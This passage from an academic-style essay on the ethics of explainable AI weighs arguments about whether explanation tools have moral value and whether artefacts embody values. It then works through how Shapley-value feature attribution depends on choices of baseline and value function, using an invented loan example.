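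Citizens mostly need information about procedure, such as which rules officials applied, which data developers trained the model on, and who made each choice on whose authority. Explanation tools can supply some of the missing information. Investigators can change an applicant's race in the data, hold the morally relevant facts fixed and see whether the result changes, although models are good at inferring race from other inputs. Lazar would also like developers to build models that show how much each input contributed, where possible. But he concludes that publicity does not require a technical explanation of how opaque models work.

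### Reasons that two people can share

Brand and Nannini begin with the person who uses the model. They follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a moral duty binds two people only if it would still bind both with their roles reversed. A business owner who demands that a bank employee judge a loan application on its merits must accept that the employee could demand the same if they changed places. Both must also be able to share their reasons. An AI system cannot change places with the applicant because it lacks human vulnerability and does not justify its actions by moral norms as people do, so the duty stays with the employee.

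An employee who approves an opaque recommendation can give no reason except that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini say such an employee acts as an instrument of the system. With an explanation, the employee can consider the system's reasons and adopt or reject them.

If *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* is right, one difficulty is that a tool reports causes and the employee has to work out whether they are reasons. Another is that the employee may already have a good reason to follow the model, which is that it has been right far more often than they have.

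Brand and Nannini's answer to whether explainable AI has moral value fits the instrumental view of the tools. They say the tools have "instrumental moral value" but no normative character of their own. The duty of reciprocity they describe holds between people, and the tools help people fulfil it.

### The case for relying on accuracy

Some philosophers think that explanations are unnecessary if an AI system has a good enough track record. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) sets out several of their arguments and disputes them.

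Alex John London argues that hospitals should judge AI systems as they judge drugs, by testing whether they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it helps. They have also sometimes chosen treatments that harmed patients because they were confident in a theory. If hospitals chose a system they could understand over a more accurate one, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

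Buijsman answers that explaining how a drug works is different from explaining the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why a particular patient should take it, by pointing to the diagnosis and the trials. Lazar accepts that accuracy may matter more than explanation in medicine, where researchers can run trials and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. But he doubts that this applies to the exercise of power. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. He adds that we have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

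Durán and Jongsma rely on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They require more of a program than a high test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not meet their standard even if it scored well, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of crime.

They also argue that explanation tools lead to a regress. If doctors cannot trust a model until a tool explains it, they cannot trust the tool until something explains the tool. Buijsman replies that some tools use an open method and correctly report part of a model's behaviour without making the whole model understandable. Counterfactual explanations are an example. If the refused applicant is told in a letter that they would have passed with seven years in the job, anyone with access to the bank's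 model can check this by entering (3, 7) and seeing that the total is 10.

Krishnan looks for substitutes for explanations, given the purposes they might serve. Investigators can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups and examining the training data, without interpreting the model. When a doctor's conclusion differs from a model's, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which inputs the model used. Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination. But the two conclusions can differ even when they are based on the same inputs, and people normally settle such disagreements by comparing reasons.

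These critics make a good case that hospitals and regulators can often decide whether to trust a system without an explanation of how it works. They offer less to the person who receives the decision. An audit may show that a bank treats women fairly on the whole, but a woman it refuses may still have no idea what to do next.

### Robbins's two opaque processes

Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that explanation tools have no ethical value. His argument depends on whether anyone can check the output.

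Robbins argues that people who can check a model's output already have the control that an explanation was supposed to give them. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check the result with a biopsy. In a game such as chess, the final result helps to show whether a surprising move was good.

Nobody can check in the same way whether a hiring model has picked the best candidate, because even if the new employee does well, someone else might have done better. People on hiring committees deal with this by debating the criteria, so an accurate report of the model's criteria would be useful. Robbins doubts that a tool can provide one. People use machine learning to find patterns that they cannot put into words, so the tool has to translate those patterns into human terms, and nobody can compare the translation with the original. The employer would be adding a second opaque process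 to the first. Robbins likens this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

His argument about checkable outputs works only if someone checks them. Doctors biopsy moles that a model flags, but probably not most of those it classifies as harmless, so a missed cancer may not be found until much later. If an explanation showed that the model had responded to a shadow in the photograph, the doctor would have a reason to look again.

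Robbins also asks too much of the translation, because people can test parts of it even if they cannot verify all of it. If a tool reports that a candidate's address lowered the score, the employer can change the address and run the model again. Robbins is right that this won't prove the model uses no hidden proxy for race. But finding one would still be ethically valuable, because the employer could then reject the result.

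Robbins's conclusion is also broader than his argument. He considers only post hoc explanations of single outputs, and leaves out models that people can read directly and tools that describe a model's general behaviour. His argument gives good grounds for caution about LIME and SHAP, but it does not show that explainability as such lacks ethical value. He ends by advising people to avoid black-box models whenever they need to interpret the results, which makes sense only if an accurate explanation is worth having.

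### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that even people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations. A hospital may buy an accurate model and still make poor decisions with it, because people often ignore a model's good advice or follow its bad advice, as experiments show.

People also have to correct mistakes after a decision. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion. To argue that, the applicant has to know the bank's reasoning. Engineers similarly need to know why a system made a mistake. They could easily guess why Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, but many faults are harder to diagnose.

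The evidence for this argument is mixed, as Buijsman acknowledges. Feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He points out that the participants did not understand the models any better either, and infers that the tools failed to explain them. That is reasonable, but if he is right, the benefits of a successful explanation are largely untested. A few studies did find that people relied less on wrong advice when researchers had designed the explanation for the task. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, nobody can object to it on grounds of outcome.

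Buijsman also accepts the arguments from self-advocacy, autonomy and legitimacy. But if they all required a readable model, hospitals and governments could not use opaque systems for any high-stakes decision. He proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that the AI system's role must allow them to.

One system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor decides whether the patient has sepsis and can explain the diagnosis entirely from the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined patients' scans independently, and either could refer a patient for further tests. A health insurer lets its model approve claims but not reject them. Claims with low scores go to an employee who assesses them without AI assistance,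 so somebody can explain every rejection.

Some unexplained steps remain in these arrangements. If the AI system alone flags a scan, the patient goes for further tests, and nobody may be able to tell her what it detected. The insurer might pay one claim automatically and make a similar claimant wait for an employee, for reasons nobody knows. Buijsman defends automatic approvals as reliable and notes that people have no need to contest them. This defence seems sufficient for a quick payment but is less satisfactory for the patient, since a false alarm can harm her.

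### When a tool provides the explanation that people are owed

In Buijsman's sepsis example, a doctor can fulfil a duty to explain without using an explanation tool. Such a duty makes explaining morally important, but it makes a tool morally important only if the tool's output is the explanation owed, or a necessary part of it. For instance, a court owes an interpreter to a defendant who does not speak its language. That duty does not make translation apps morally important in general. If the court relies on an app, the app matters morally in that trial, and the court has done its duty only if the defendant can follow the proceedings.

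Whether a tool's output counts as the explanation owed depends on why it is owed. The earlier feature attribution compares the refused applicant with the average one. This might help a loan officer decide whether to endorse the refusal, as Brand and Nannini want. It could mislead an applicant who wants to plan ahead, which is Vaassen's concern, because someone who reached the average income and time in the job would still have too few points for the loan. The attribution also leaves out the reasons for the rule, which Vredenburgh requires, and the authority of the people who chose it, which matters to Lazar.

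The bank could meet most of these demands without a tool. Its formula fits on one line, so the bank could send the applicant a letter with the formula, the reason it gives so much weight to time in the job, and the name of the manager who set the threshold at 10. A bank with an opaque model may need a tool to discover what rule it is applying. If the tool identifies the wrong rule, the bank still owes the applicant an explanation.

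## Can a technical tool contain a value at all?

The duties discussed so far fall on people and organisations. A bank may owe an applicant an explanation, but a program such as SHAP has no duties. Defenders of the instrumental view similarly argue that people choose values, and engineers then build tools that serve those values well or badly. Philosophers of technology have argued for decades about whether this is true of technology in general, mostly using examples such as guns, bridges and sea dikes.

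### From a value to a working program

In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described how engineers get from a value to a design, in a scheme he called the values hierarchy. They first translate the value into norms, general instructions about what to do or avoid. They then translate the norms into requirements specific enough to build and test. Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions one of his examples, the design of housing for chickens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that the hens should have enough living space, and the matching requirement is a minimum floor area for each bird. The farmer provides the floor area for the sake of living space, and the living space for the sake of welfare.

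Software adds a fourth layer, the mechanism that meets the requirement. A program that advises refused loan applicants might pass through the layers like this:

1. The value is respect for the applicant's autonomy.
2. The norm is to tell people whom the bank refuses how they could get a loan.
3. The requirement is that every refusal letter describes at least one change that would bring the total to 10, and leaves out changes the applicant cannot make.
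4. The mechanism is a program that searches for such changes and prints the smallest one.

On the instrumental view, the moral decisions are over by the second step. The rest is engineering.

But the upper layers do not determine the lower ones. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for a European project on digital farming, describes the relation between the layers as translation rather than deduction. In its example, which also concerns autonomy, a norm against steering users' decisions becomes a requirement that the system always show the different options with their pros and cons. Another team could accept the same norm and show fewer options, because a long list can steer people too. In the loan case, the programmer has to decide what "smallest" means. The three changes described earlier, in income, in time in the job or in both, each add exactly five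 points, so none is smaller on the bank's own scale, and autonomy does not settle which one to print.

Van de Poel suggested two checks on the first translation. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to respond to it properly. But deciding whether a response is appropriate is a judgement about what matters. A defender of the instrumental view can accept this but reply that a person still makes the judgement, even if that person is a programmer working late in the project. People would then still supply the values, as the layered picture holds, but they would go on choosing them for longer than it allows.

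In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency as a state in which relevant, understandable information about something is available to a particular audience and sufficient for a particular purpose. Someone has to specify that audience and purpose, so an engineer cannot start on a "transparent" lending model without knowing who will read the explanation and what they need it for. Hayes and colleagues give transparency instrumental value and also hold that algorithms are not value neutral, so they treat the two claims as compatible.

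### Does the method limit the values?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew a similar distinction in 2020 for AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. The normative part of the problem is to decide which values or principles a system should follow, and the technical part is to build a system that reliably follows them. Gabriel argues that the methods engineers use affect which values they can put into a system, so they can't solve the technical part first and insert the values later. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. That method is better suited to moral theories based on bringing about the best results than to those based on strict rights.

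An explanation tool could limit its users in the same way. A bank can use the numbers from feature attribution to show applicants which inputs lowered their scores. Lazar would like the bank to show who authorised the rule, but the numbers can't show that. A bank that relies on the tool for all its explanations will probably neglect whatever the tool can't express.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give the layers a mathematical form. They treat norms as constraints that an action either meets or breaks, and values as objectives that an action can serve to different degrees. If *s* is the applicant's file and *a* is a possible letter, the system should

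choose the *a* that maximises *v*(*s*, *a*), subject to (*s*, *a*) ∈ *AR*.

Here *v* measures how well the letter serves the value, and *AR* is the "acceptable region", the set of letters that break no norm. When several values matter, another function combines their scores into one.

That further function can decide the outcome. Suppose the bank rates two lawful letters from 0 to 10. A detailed letter gets 9 for usefulness to the applicant and 2 for keeping the model secret, while a vague letter gets 4 and 8. With equal weights, the vague letter wins by 6 to 5.5. If usefulness counts for 60% and secrecy for 40%, the detailed letter wins by 6.2 to 5.6. Leaving the weights equal therefore favours the bank here, though a programmer may think of it as not taking sides. Sileno and Zurek also include the evaluation of norms in technical governance, because constraints can rule out valuable actions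 or go out of date. Their model is a sketch, and they have not tried it on a working system.

### Generating explanations and governing them

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) distinguishes generating explanations from governing them. Tools such as SHAP generate explanations for one prediction at a time. Governing them means checking whether an organisation can explain its decisions to the required standard, across all its cases and over time.

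Pathak followed a fraud-detection model that processed 50,000 transactions a day, and each week scored the explanations for 500 of its decisions. Half of the score depended on how much of the prediction the main inputs accounted for, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs alike, and 20% on whether similar cases kept getting similar explanations. A decision passed if its explanation scored at least 0.75, or 0.90 for transactions above $10,000. After a year the model was as accurate as before, but the share of decisions that failed this test had risen from 11% to 23%. Pathak calls this a breach, although 23% is below the limit of 25%. The case is also only one system, described by one author. It illustrates the distinction better than it supports Pathak's claim to have predicted the breach six months ahead.

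Compliance staff, outside lawyers, engineers and managers chose the thresholds over four weeks of consultation. Under these thresholds, customers have less assurance of a good explanation when the bank blocks a small payment than when it blocks a large one. That is a judgement about whose explanations matter most, and SHAP's developers had no part in it, which fits the instrumental view. But once a programmer has written 0.75 and 0.90 into monitoring software, another bank can install it and adopt the same judgement without consulting anyone. It is natural to say that the software now contains the judgement, though some philosophers deny that this can be literally true.

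### Pitt's case for neutrality

Traditional ethics judges people and their acts. Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, point out that on this view it is a mistake to call a gun either bad or neutral, because objects are not open to moral judgement at all. Some philosophers respond by treating artefacts as moral agents. Others claim, more modestly, that artefacts can embody values through their design and not only through a particular use.

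Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, rejects even the modest claim. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act, and objects can't endorse anything. Pitt recognises that this definition may settle the question too easily, so he also argues from an example made famous by the political theorist Langdon Winner. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, in order to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt asks where in the blueprints anyone could find Moses's value. The drawings give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and the height is no more recognisable as a prejudice than the depth is.

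Pitt's other argument is that too many people shape a product. Engineers propose designs, managers choose among them, and manufacturers and marketers make further decisions, each guided by their own values. If all these values ended up in the product, he argues, nobody could tell them apart, and saying that the product had values would mean very little.

Pitt's argument depends on conceding that every human decision involves values, including every decision an engineer makes. A leading defender of neutrality therefore accepts that building a tool requires value choices, although many of the values he has in mind, such as testability, are not moral ones. Van de Poel, in *Design for values*, agrees that design always rests at least implicitly on value-laden considerations. They disagree about whether values remain in the finished tool. Listing the choices that SHAP's developers faced would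 not refute Pitt, because he could accept every item.

### Looking for values in the right place

Miller replies that a value can be present without being visible. City benches with bars between the seats stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what the bars are for. He also thinks people can often detect values by looking at what an object does. He proposes a sufficient condition: an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. If Winner's story is true, the bridge height in the blueprint meets this condition and the roadbed depth does not, because a roadbed has to be deep enough to carry traffic, while only the wish to exclude buses explains such a low bridge.

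Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts last. Moses died in 1981, but low bridges would go on stopping buses whatever later officials thought about race. Default software settings can last in the same way because most users never change them.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, clarifies what each side has to prove. The strong neutrality thesis holds that artefacts cannot embody moral values. One possible counterexample would refute it, even an invented one, so it does not matter whether historians confirm the story about Moses. Heyndels also corrects Pitt's definition by distinguishing a value, such as fairness, from people's endorsement of it.

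Heyndels's main argument in *Technology and Neutrality* is about how to describe an artefact. Pitt finds no values in a road, only bricks, stones and pavement, but a purely physical description would not identify it as a road either. To recognise it as a road, people have to know about functions and intentions. Biologists and social scientists identify functions by investigation, and Heyndels argues that people can identify an artefact's values in much the same way. The same reasoning applies to code. People call SHAP an explanation tool even though nobody could point to the line that contains explanation, so the absence of a line that contains fairness doesn't show that it contains no values.

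Heyndels and Miller have shown that Pitt's search through the blueprints proves little. They have not yet shown which tools embody which values, and doing so requires a more exact test.

### Designing for a value and succeeding

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) propose the best-known test. To embody a value, a tool must be connected with something that matters for its own sake, such as safety, and not merely be useful. They argue that if a value always comes with a reason to respond in some positive way, then instrumental value may not be a real value. A sharp knife, for example, is good for cutting, but its sharpness gives nobody a reason to cut anything.

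Under their test, an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and, because of that design, it serves the value in proper use. A sea dike passes because engineers design it to keep people safe from floods, and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that bad value because its makers did not design it for killing. A faulty pacemaker also fails the test because it does not serve the patient's well-being, even though its makers designed it to.

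Kroes and van de Poel also distinguish between intended, embodied and realised values. The intended value is the one the designers have in mind. The embodied value is one that they intend and that the system serves when people use it properly. The realised value is whatever comes about in practice. In the loan example, the developers of the advice program might intend to support applicants' autonomy. If the advice is sound, the program embodies that value. If the bank's clerks then forget to post the letters, the program still embodies autonomy, but the value isn't realised.

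In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems, which he treats as made up of people and institutions as well as software. Unlike dikes, some AI systems keep changing after their designers have finished, and he says that such a system can "disembody" a value. For example, if the advice program kept learning from customers' reactions and began selecting the letters that produced the fewest complaints, it might gradually replace useful advice with soothing advice, although nobody had decided that it should.

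The account is weakest on unintended harm. Van de Poel considers a recommender system built to serve customers that regularly traps them in echo chambers. On his account, the system does not embody a bad value, because nobody designed it to do this. He says it fails to embody certain good values, and that once the harm keeps recurring, its designers have a duty to change it. Most faults in explanation tools are probably of this kind, since careless defaults are more common than malicious ones. If a tool's default had misled applicants for ten years, it would seem too lenient to say only that the tool lacked a good value.

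In *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo argue from the philosophy of science that methods and concepts can promote some values at the expense of others, whatever their makers intended. For a long time mainstream economists did not count housewives' work as labour. A method that leaves this work out can make it seem less important, even if no economist chose the method for that reason. Ratti and Russo write "promote" rather than "cause" because other factors also affect which values people endorse.

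### Klenk's alternative: what a tool enables people to do

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks accounts of embodied value should leave out intention. One of his objections to using it is that intentions are hard to discover. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local, safe or pleasant to touch, and nobody can tell which from the finished object. Another is that an intention-based test may assign different values to two identical objects if a second manufacturer makes an exact replica for a different purpose. Klenk also objects that the test fixes an object's values at the design stage, although people often find new uses for old things.

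Van de Poel has a reply to the last two objections. He regards an artefact as a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how to use it and for what. People who develop a new use and teach it to others have in effect redesigned the artefact, and it may then embody a new value. He accepts that two identical objects with different use plans may also embody different values. Suppose two companies sell the same attribution code. One company's manual explains how to check a model for discrimination, and the other's explains how to keep customers satisfied. For van de Poel these are different artefacts. A published manual also makes the intention behind the tool easier to discover. The reply works less well for people who download free code and never read the manual.

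Klenk's own account relies on affordances, a term from psychology for what an object enables a particular user to do. A light chair affords lifting to most adults but not to a small child. In his view, an artefact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy, even if nobody ever fires it.

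An obvious objection is that almost any object enables people to do almost anything. Klenk himself mentions a comic film about a murderer whose weapon is a spoon. A sensible version of the account would have to consider how much easier an object makes an action, since a rifle helps a killer far more than a spoon does. Embodied value would then be a matter of degree and could be studied partly by experiment. To learn which values an explanation tool embodied, researchers would have to find out what people could do with it that they could not do before.

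### Do the values stay with people?

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) think that both tests look for values in the wrong place. They distinguish a program from the larger system of people, rules and machines in which it runs. Their clearest example is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology, which a social network showed to fewer women than men. The network auctioned each advertising space, and showing the job to young women cost more because other advertisers paid more to reach them. Someone who read only the auction's code would have found no bias against women in it.

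Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that values remain in people, who attribute them to a system because of its effects. They object to Klenk that an affordance is a relation between an object and a user, so it cannot be inside the object. They argue against van de Poel using the example of the Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Its designers intended it to protect Israeli lives, while some other people associate it with Western domination. They also ask whether the value would have left the system if attackers found a tactic that defeats it.

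Van de Poel could answer that the system still embodies the value but failed to realise it on that occasion. This answer weakens if the new tactic becomes normal. The system would then no longer serve the value even when used properly, so it would have lost the value without any change to its code.

If embodying a value is a relation between a design and its usual surroundings, a tool's value can change while its code stays the same. Similarly, a key stops opening a door when somebody changes the lock, but its shape still explains why it used to open that door and not the one next to it. Miller makes a similar allowance when he says that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, but that within a human setting one can still ask what the gun itself contributes.

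In the same collection as Pitt's chapter, Verbeek also places morality in the relations between people and things. He argues elsewhere that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller doubts that such descriptions hold for everyone. He carried a rifle for about three years in the military and felt as if it were a heavy broomstick, while a man who grew up in the South Bronx remembered that a gun had made him feel like a superhero. The same caution applies to claims about how a chart of attributions changes how a loan officer sees an applicant.

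Johnson and Verdicchio are right to object to the word "contain", and their warning that rewriting code may not remove a bias is useful in practice. But they accept that artefacts have characteristics that give people reasons to attribute values to them. Their critique therefore leaves open the most useful question about explanation tools, which is whether a tool's design helps to explain who benefits.

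### Two tools at the same bank

We can compare the accounts by applying them to two programs in the invented loan case. The attribution program assigns each input a share of the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. Its developers wanted an accurate report of the model's behaviour and had no particular reader in mind. The recourse program is the one described earlier, whose developers wanted to help applicants get a loan.

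| Account | Attribution program | Recourse program |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No value. Values belong to the developers and the bank. | No value, for the same reason. |
| Kroes and van de Poel | No moral value, because the developers aimed only at accuracy. | Autonomy, if the advice works in proper use. |
| Miller | No verdict, because technical reasons can justify its features. | Autonomy, if only the applicant's interest justifies leaving out impossible changes. |
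| Heyndels | Possibly a bad value, if misleading applicants has become one of its functions. | Autonomy, because of its intended function. |
| Klenk | Several values, good and bad, depending on what it enables each user to do. | Autonomy, for applicants who can act on the advice. |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | None in the program. People attribute values to the whole lending system. | None in the program, for the same reason. |

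Anyone who thinks that artefacts can embody values can find a value in the recourse program, but only under certain conditions. If the bank raises its pass mark before the applicant comes back, the advice will fail. Kroes and van de Poel would then have to decide whether proper use requires the bank to keep its rule unchanged. Miller's condition may not be met, because the bank could leave impossible changes out of its advice simply to win back a customer. His principle would then leave open whether the program embodies a value, since it states only one way in which an artefact can do so.

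Even opponents of neutrality disagree about the attribution program, mainly over whether unintended effects can count. This case matters more in practice, because most of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used feature attribution. Kroes and van de Poel would change their verdict if the developers had written the same code to expose discrimination. Klenk would not, because the code would still let people do the same things.

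Which test is better depends on its purpose. Intention matters a great deal when people want to praise or blame a designer, but less when they ask whether a finished tool favours some values in ordinary use, whoever operates it. An applicant misled by a default setting is no better off because the programmer meant well. For the question about the tool, a test based on the tool's regular effects, with evidence that its design produces them, seems more suitable than one based on intention.

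### When one tool serves opposite ends

The strongest reason to call the attribution program neutral is that people can use it for opposite purposes. The bank's auditors could use it to check whether the model penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A consumer group could use it to prepare appeals, and the bank's complaints department could use it to write letters that discourage them. Operators can also present explanations that make a system look better than it is.

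A tool that serves two opposite ends is neutral between them only if it serves both about equally well. Soldiers can shelter behind a sea dike while they attack a village, but the dike is much better at stopping floods, so it is not neutral between the two uses. Heyndels considers a weak neutrality thesis, on which artefacts embody values but the values always conflict and cancel out. It is unclear how anyone would add up such values, and there is no obvious reason why they should always balance.

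This reply works better for the recourse program than for the attribution program. The bank could turn the recourse program against applicants only by misusing it, for instance by sending advice it knew was out of date. The auditors and the complaints department, by contrast, can both use the attribution program exactly as its manual describes. If embodied value depends on what the designers intended, a general-purpose tool like this may well have no moral value of its own, in which case the instrumental view is right about it.

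If whether a tool contains a value depends on its regular effects, we need to know where those effects come from. The bank has advantages that don't come from the program, because it has the model and the data and decides what to put in the letter. If a regulator gave the consumer group the same program and the same access, and the bank's advantage disappeared, then that advantage came from unequal access. The remedy would be a rule about who may see what.

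Equal access would not solve every problem. If the program compares applicants with the average by default, the bank and the consumer group will both receive the misleading figures described earlier, which explain the gap to the average and not the larger gap to the pass mark. The bank loses little if its clerk overlooks this, but the applicant may spend years working towards the wrong target. To prevent this, somebody would have to change the default.

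## What the mathematics of feature attribution leaves open

The comparison with the average applicant, which made the attribution program misleading, is a setting that somebody chose. SHAP and related programs divide up a prediction using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Defenders of these programs often cite a theorem that only one way of dividing a prediction meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies only after somebody has made several other choices, so the builders of attribution tools still have decisions to make about how to explain a prediction.

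### How the Shapley value divides a total

Suppose Anna earns €40 when she busks alone, Ben earns €20, and they earn €100 together. If Anna arrives first, she brings in €40 and Ben adds the other €60. If Ben arrives first, he brings in €20 and Anna adds €80. The Shapley value is each musician's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival, which is €60 for Anna and €40 for Ben.

In a feature attribution, the inputs take the place of the musicians. The total to divide is the difference between the model's output for one person and its output for a reference case. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

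*φᵢ* = Σ (|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)).

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group. The last part of the formula is what input *i* adds when it joins *S*. Sarpong and Commey explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order of the inputs.

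Shapley proved that no other formula meets all of these conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole total.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a total is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The proof breaks every problem into simple ones, in which a payout requires every member of some group to be present. In each simple problem, the dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, and efficiency and symmetry give the members equal shares. Linearity then requires the shares in the original problem to be the sums of the shares in the simple ones, so only one answer is possible.

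The symbol *v* is the value function, the rule for what counts as the model's output when only some inputs are known. "Value" has no moral meaning here. Anna can busk without Ben, so anyone can find out what she earns alone. But a lending model usually needs an income to produce any score, so somebody has to decide what its score "without income" would be. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) treats the value function as something people must define before they can calculate anything. The axioms specify how to divide the numbers that *v* supplies, but not where those numbers come from.

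The axioms are open to question too. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, note that mathematicians working on game theory called some of them "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". They ask "Desirable to whom?" when the inventors of an attribution method call its properties desirable.

### Fairness among inputs

Writers on the Shapley value often call its results fair. Chen and Guo (2026), for example, describe them as "fair allocations" in *Shapley in Context*. The word suits Anna and Ben, who could have a complaint about their shares. But inputs such as income and years in the job have no interests, so they can't be wronged by getting too small a number.

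The axioms don't refer to the people a model scores. Suppose a bank subtracted 5 points from every woman's total. Compared with a man who had the same income and time in the job, a woman would receive a share of −5 for her sex and zero for everything else. This attribution satisfies all four axioms and accurately describes an unfair rule.

Researchers can still use the shares to study fairness among people. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) trains a second model, called an inspector, to guess people's protected characteristics from explanations of the first model's predictions about them. If the inspector does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which reprints the paper, explains that approval rates may not be enough because a model can favour a group through one input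 and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel out. The inspector could detect this, but the idea that groups deserve equal treatment comes from the researchers, not Shapley's axioms.

### Two baselines for one refused applicant

The simplest value function fills in the missing inputs from a baseline, the reference case that the attribution compares a person with. In the loan example, the applicant has (3, 2), the average applicant has (4, 4), and the average applicant who just passed has (7, 3). To find the score when only the applicant's income is known, we add that income to the baseline's years in the job.

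| Inputs taken from the applicant | Score with baseline (4, 4) | Score with baseline (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 |
| Income | 7 | 6 |
| Years in the job | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Relative to the average applicant, income lowers the score by 1 whether it is counted first (from 8 to 7) or second (from 6 to 5). Years in the job lower it by 2 in either order, so the shares are −1 for income and −2 for years in the job. Relative to applicants who just passed, the shares are −4 for income and −1 for years in the job.

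The order makes no difference because the bank adds its inputs. *Beyond Demographic Parity* states that for any linear model, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's figure and the average. Both weights are 1 here, so each share is the applicant's figure minus the baseline's.

The main reason for the refusal changes with the baseline. A letter would list time in the job first under the first baseline, and low income first under the second. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both cases, and both sets of shares satisfy the axioms.

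In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use this freedom to help refused applicants. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. If our applicant couldn't extend their time in the job, the bank could use (8, 2) as the baseline, which just passes. The shares would then be −5 for income and zero for years in the job. Sundararajan and Najmi add that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes extra effort, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly best.

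The builder also has to decide which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether explanations agree when they concern a model's probability, the log-odds (a rescaled form of the probability) or the final yes-or-no decision. In the loan case, they can disagree. Suppose an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the baseline is again (7, 3). Replacing either input with the applicant's own figure turns the approval into a refusal, so whichever is replaced first accounts for the whole change. Averaged over both orders, each input gets −0.5, although income accounted for four-fifths of the gap in scores. With the average applicant as the baseline, both shares are zero, because the bank would refuse the average applicant too.

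### When inputs work together

Shares that add up are easy to read, but they can hide how one input's effect depends on another. Imagine a second bank that lends only to people who have both a permanent contract and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has neither. When this applicant is compared with a successful one, each missing item gets a share of −0.5. The applicant may reasonably conclude that finding a guarantor would get them halfway to a loan, but the bank would still refuse them without a permanent contract.

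Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that additivity suits linear models with independent inputs but misleads people who read complex models the same way. They call its use a "value-laden choice" because researchers put a tidy mathematical ideal ahead of the data's real complexity. They would rather start by studying what particular users need.

Their examples mostly concern values in the pursuit of knowledge, such as simplicity and generality. A data scientist who wants a quick overview may accept the simplification without wronging anyone. The simplification becomes morally important when a lender sends the shares to someone who will act on them, knowing that the person will probably misread them.

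### A postcode that stands in for ethnicity

Correlated inputs raise a further difficulty, which affects how people look for discrimination. Suppose a model reads only a postcode flag and outputs its value, 0 or 1, ignoring an ethnicity flag that is also in the data. Each flag is 1 for half the people, and the two always match. Somebody with both flags at 1 gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the attribution has to divide up that difference.

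An interventional value function keeps the known inputs fixed and fills in the others with values from people chosen at random, while a conditional value function uses only people who match the known inputs.

| Known inputs | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when ethnicity alone is known. Under the interventional rule, the postcode is still random, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, everyone with the same ethnicity also has a postcode flag of 1, so the expected output is 1.

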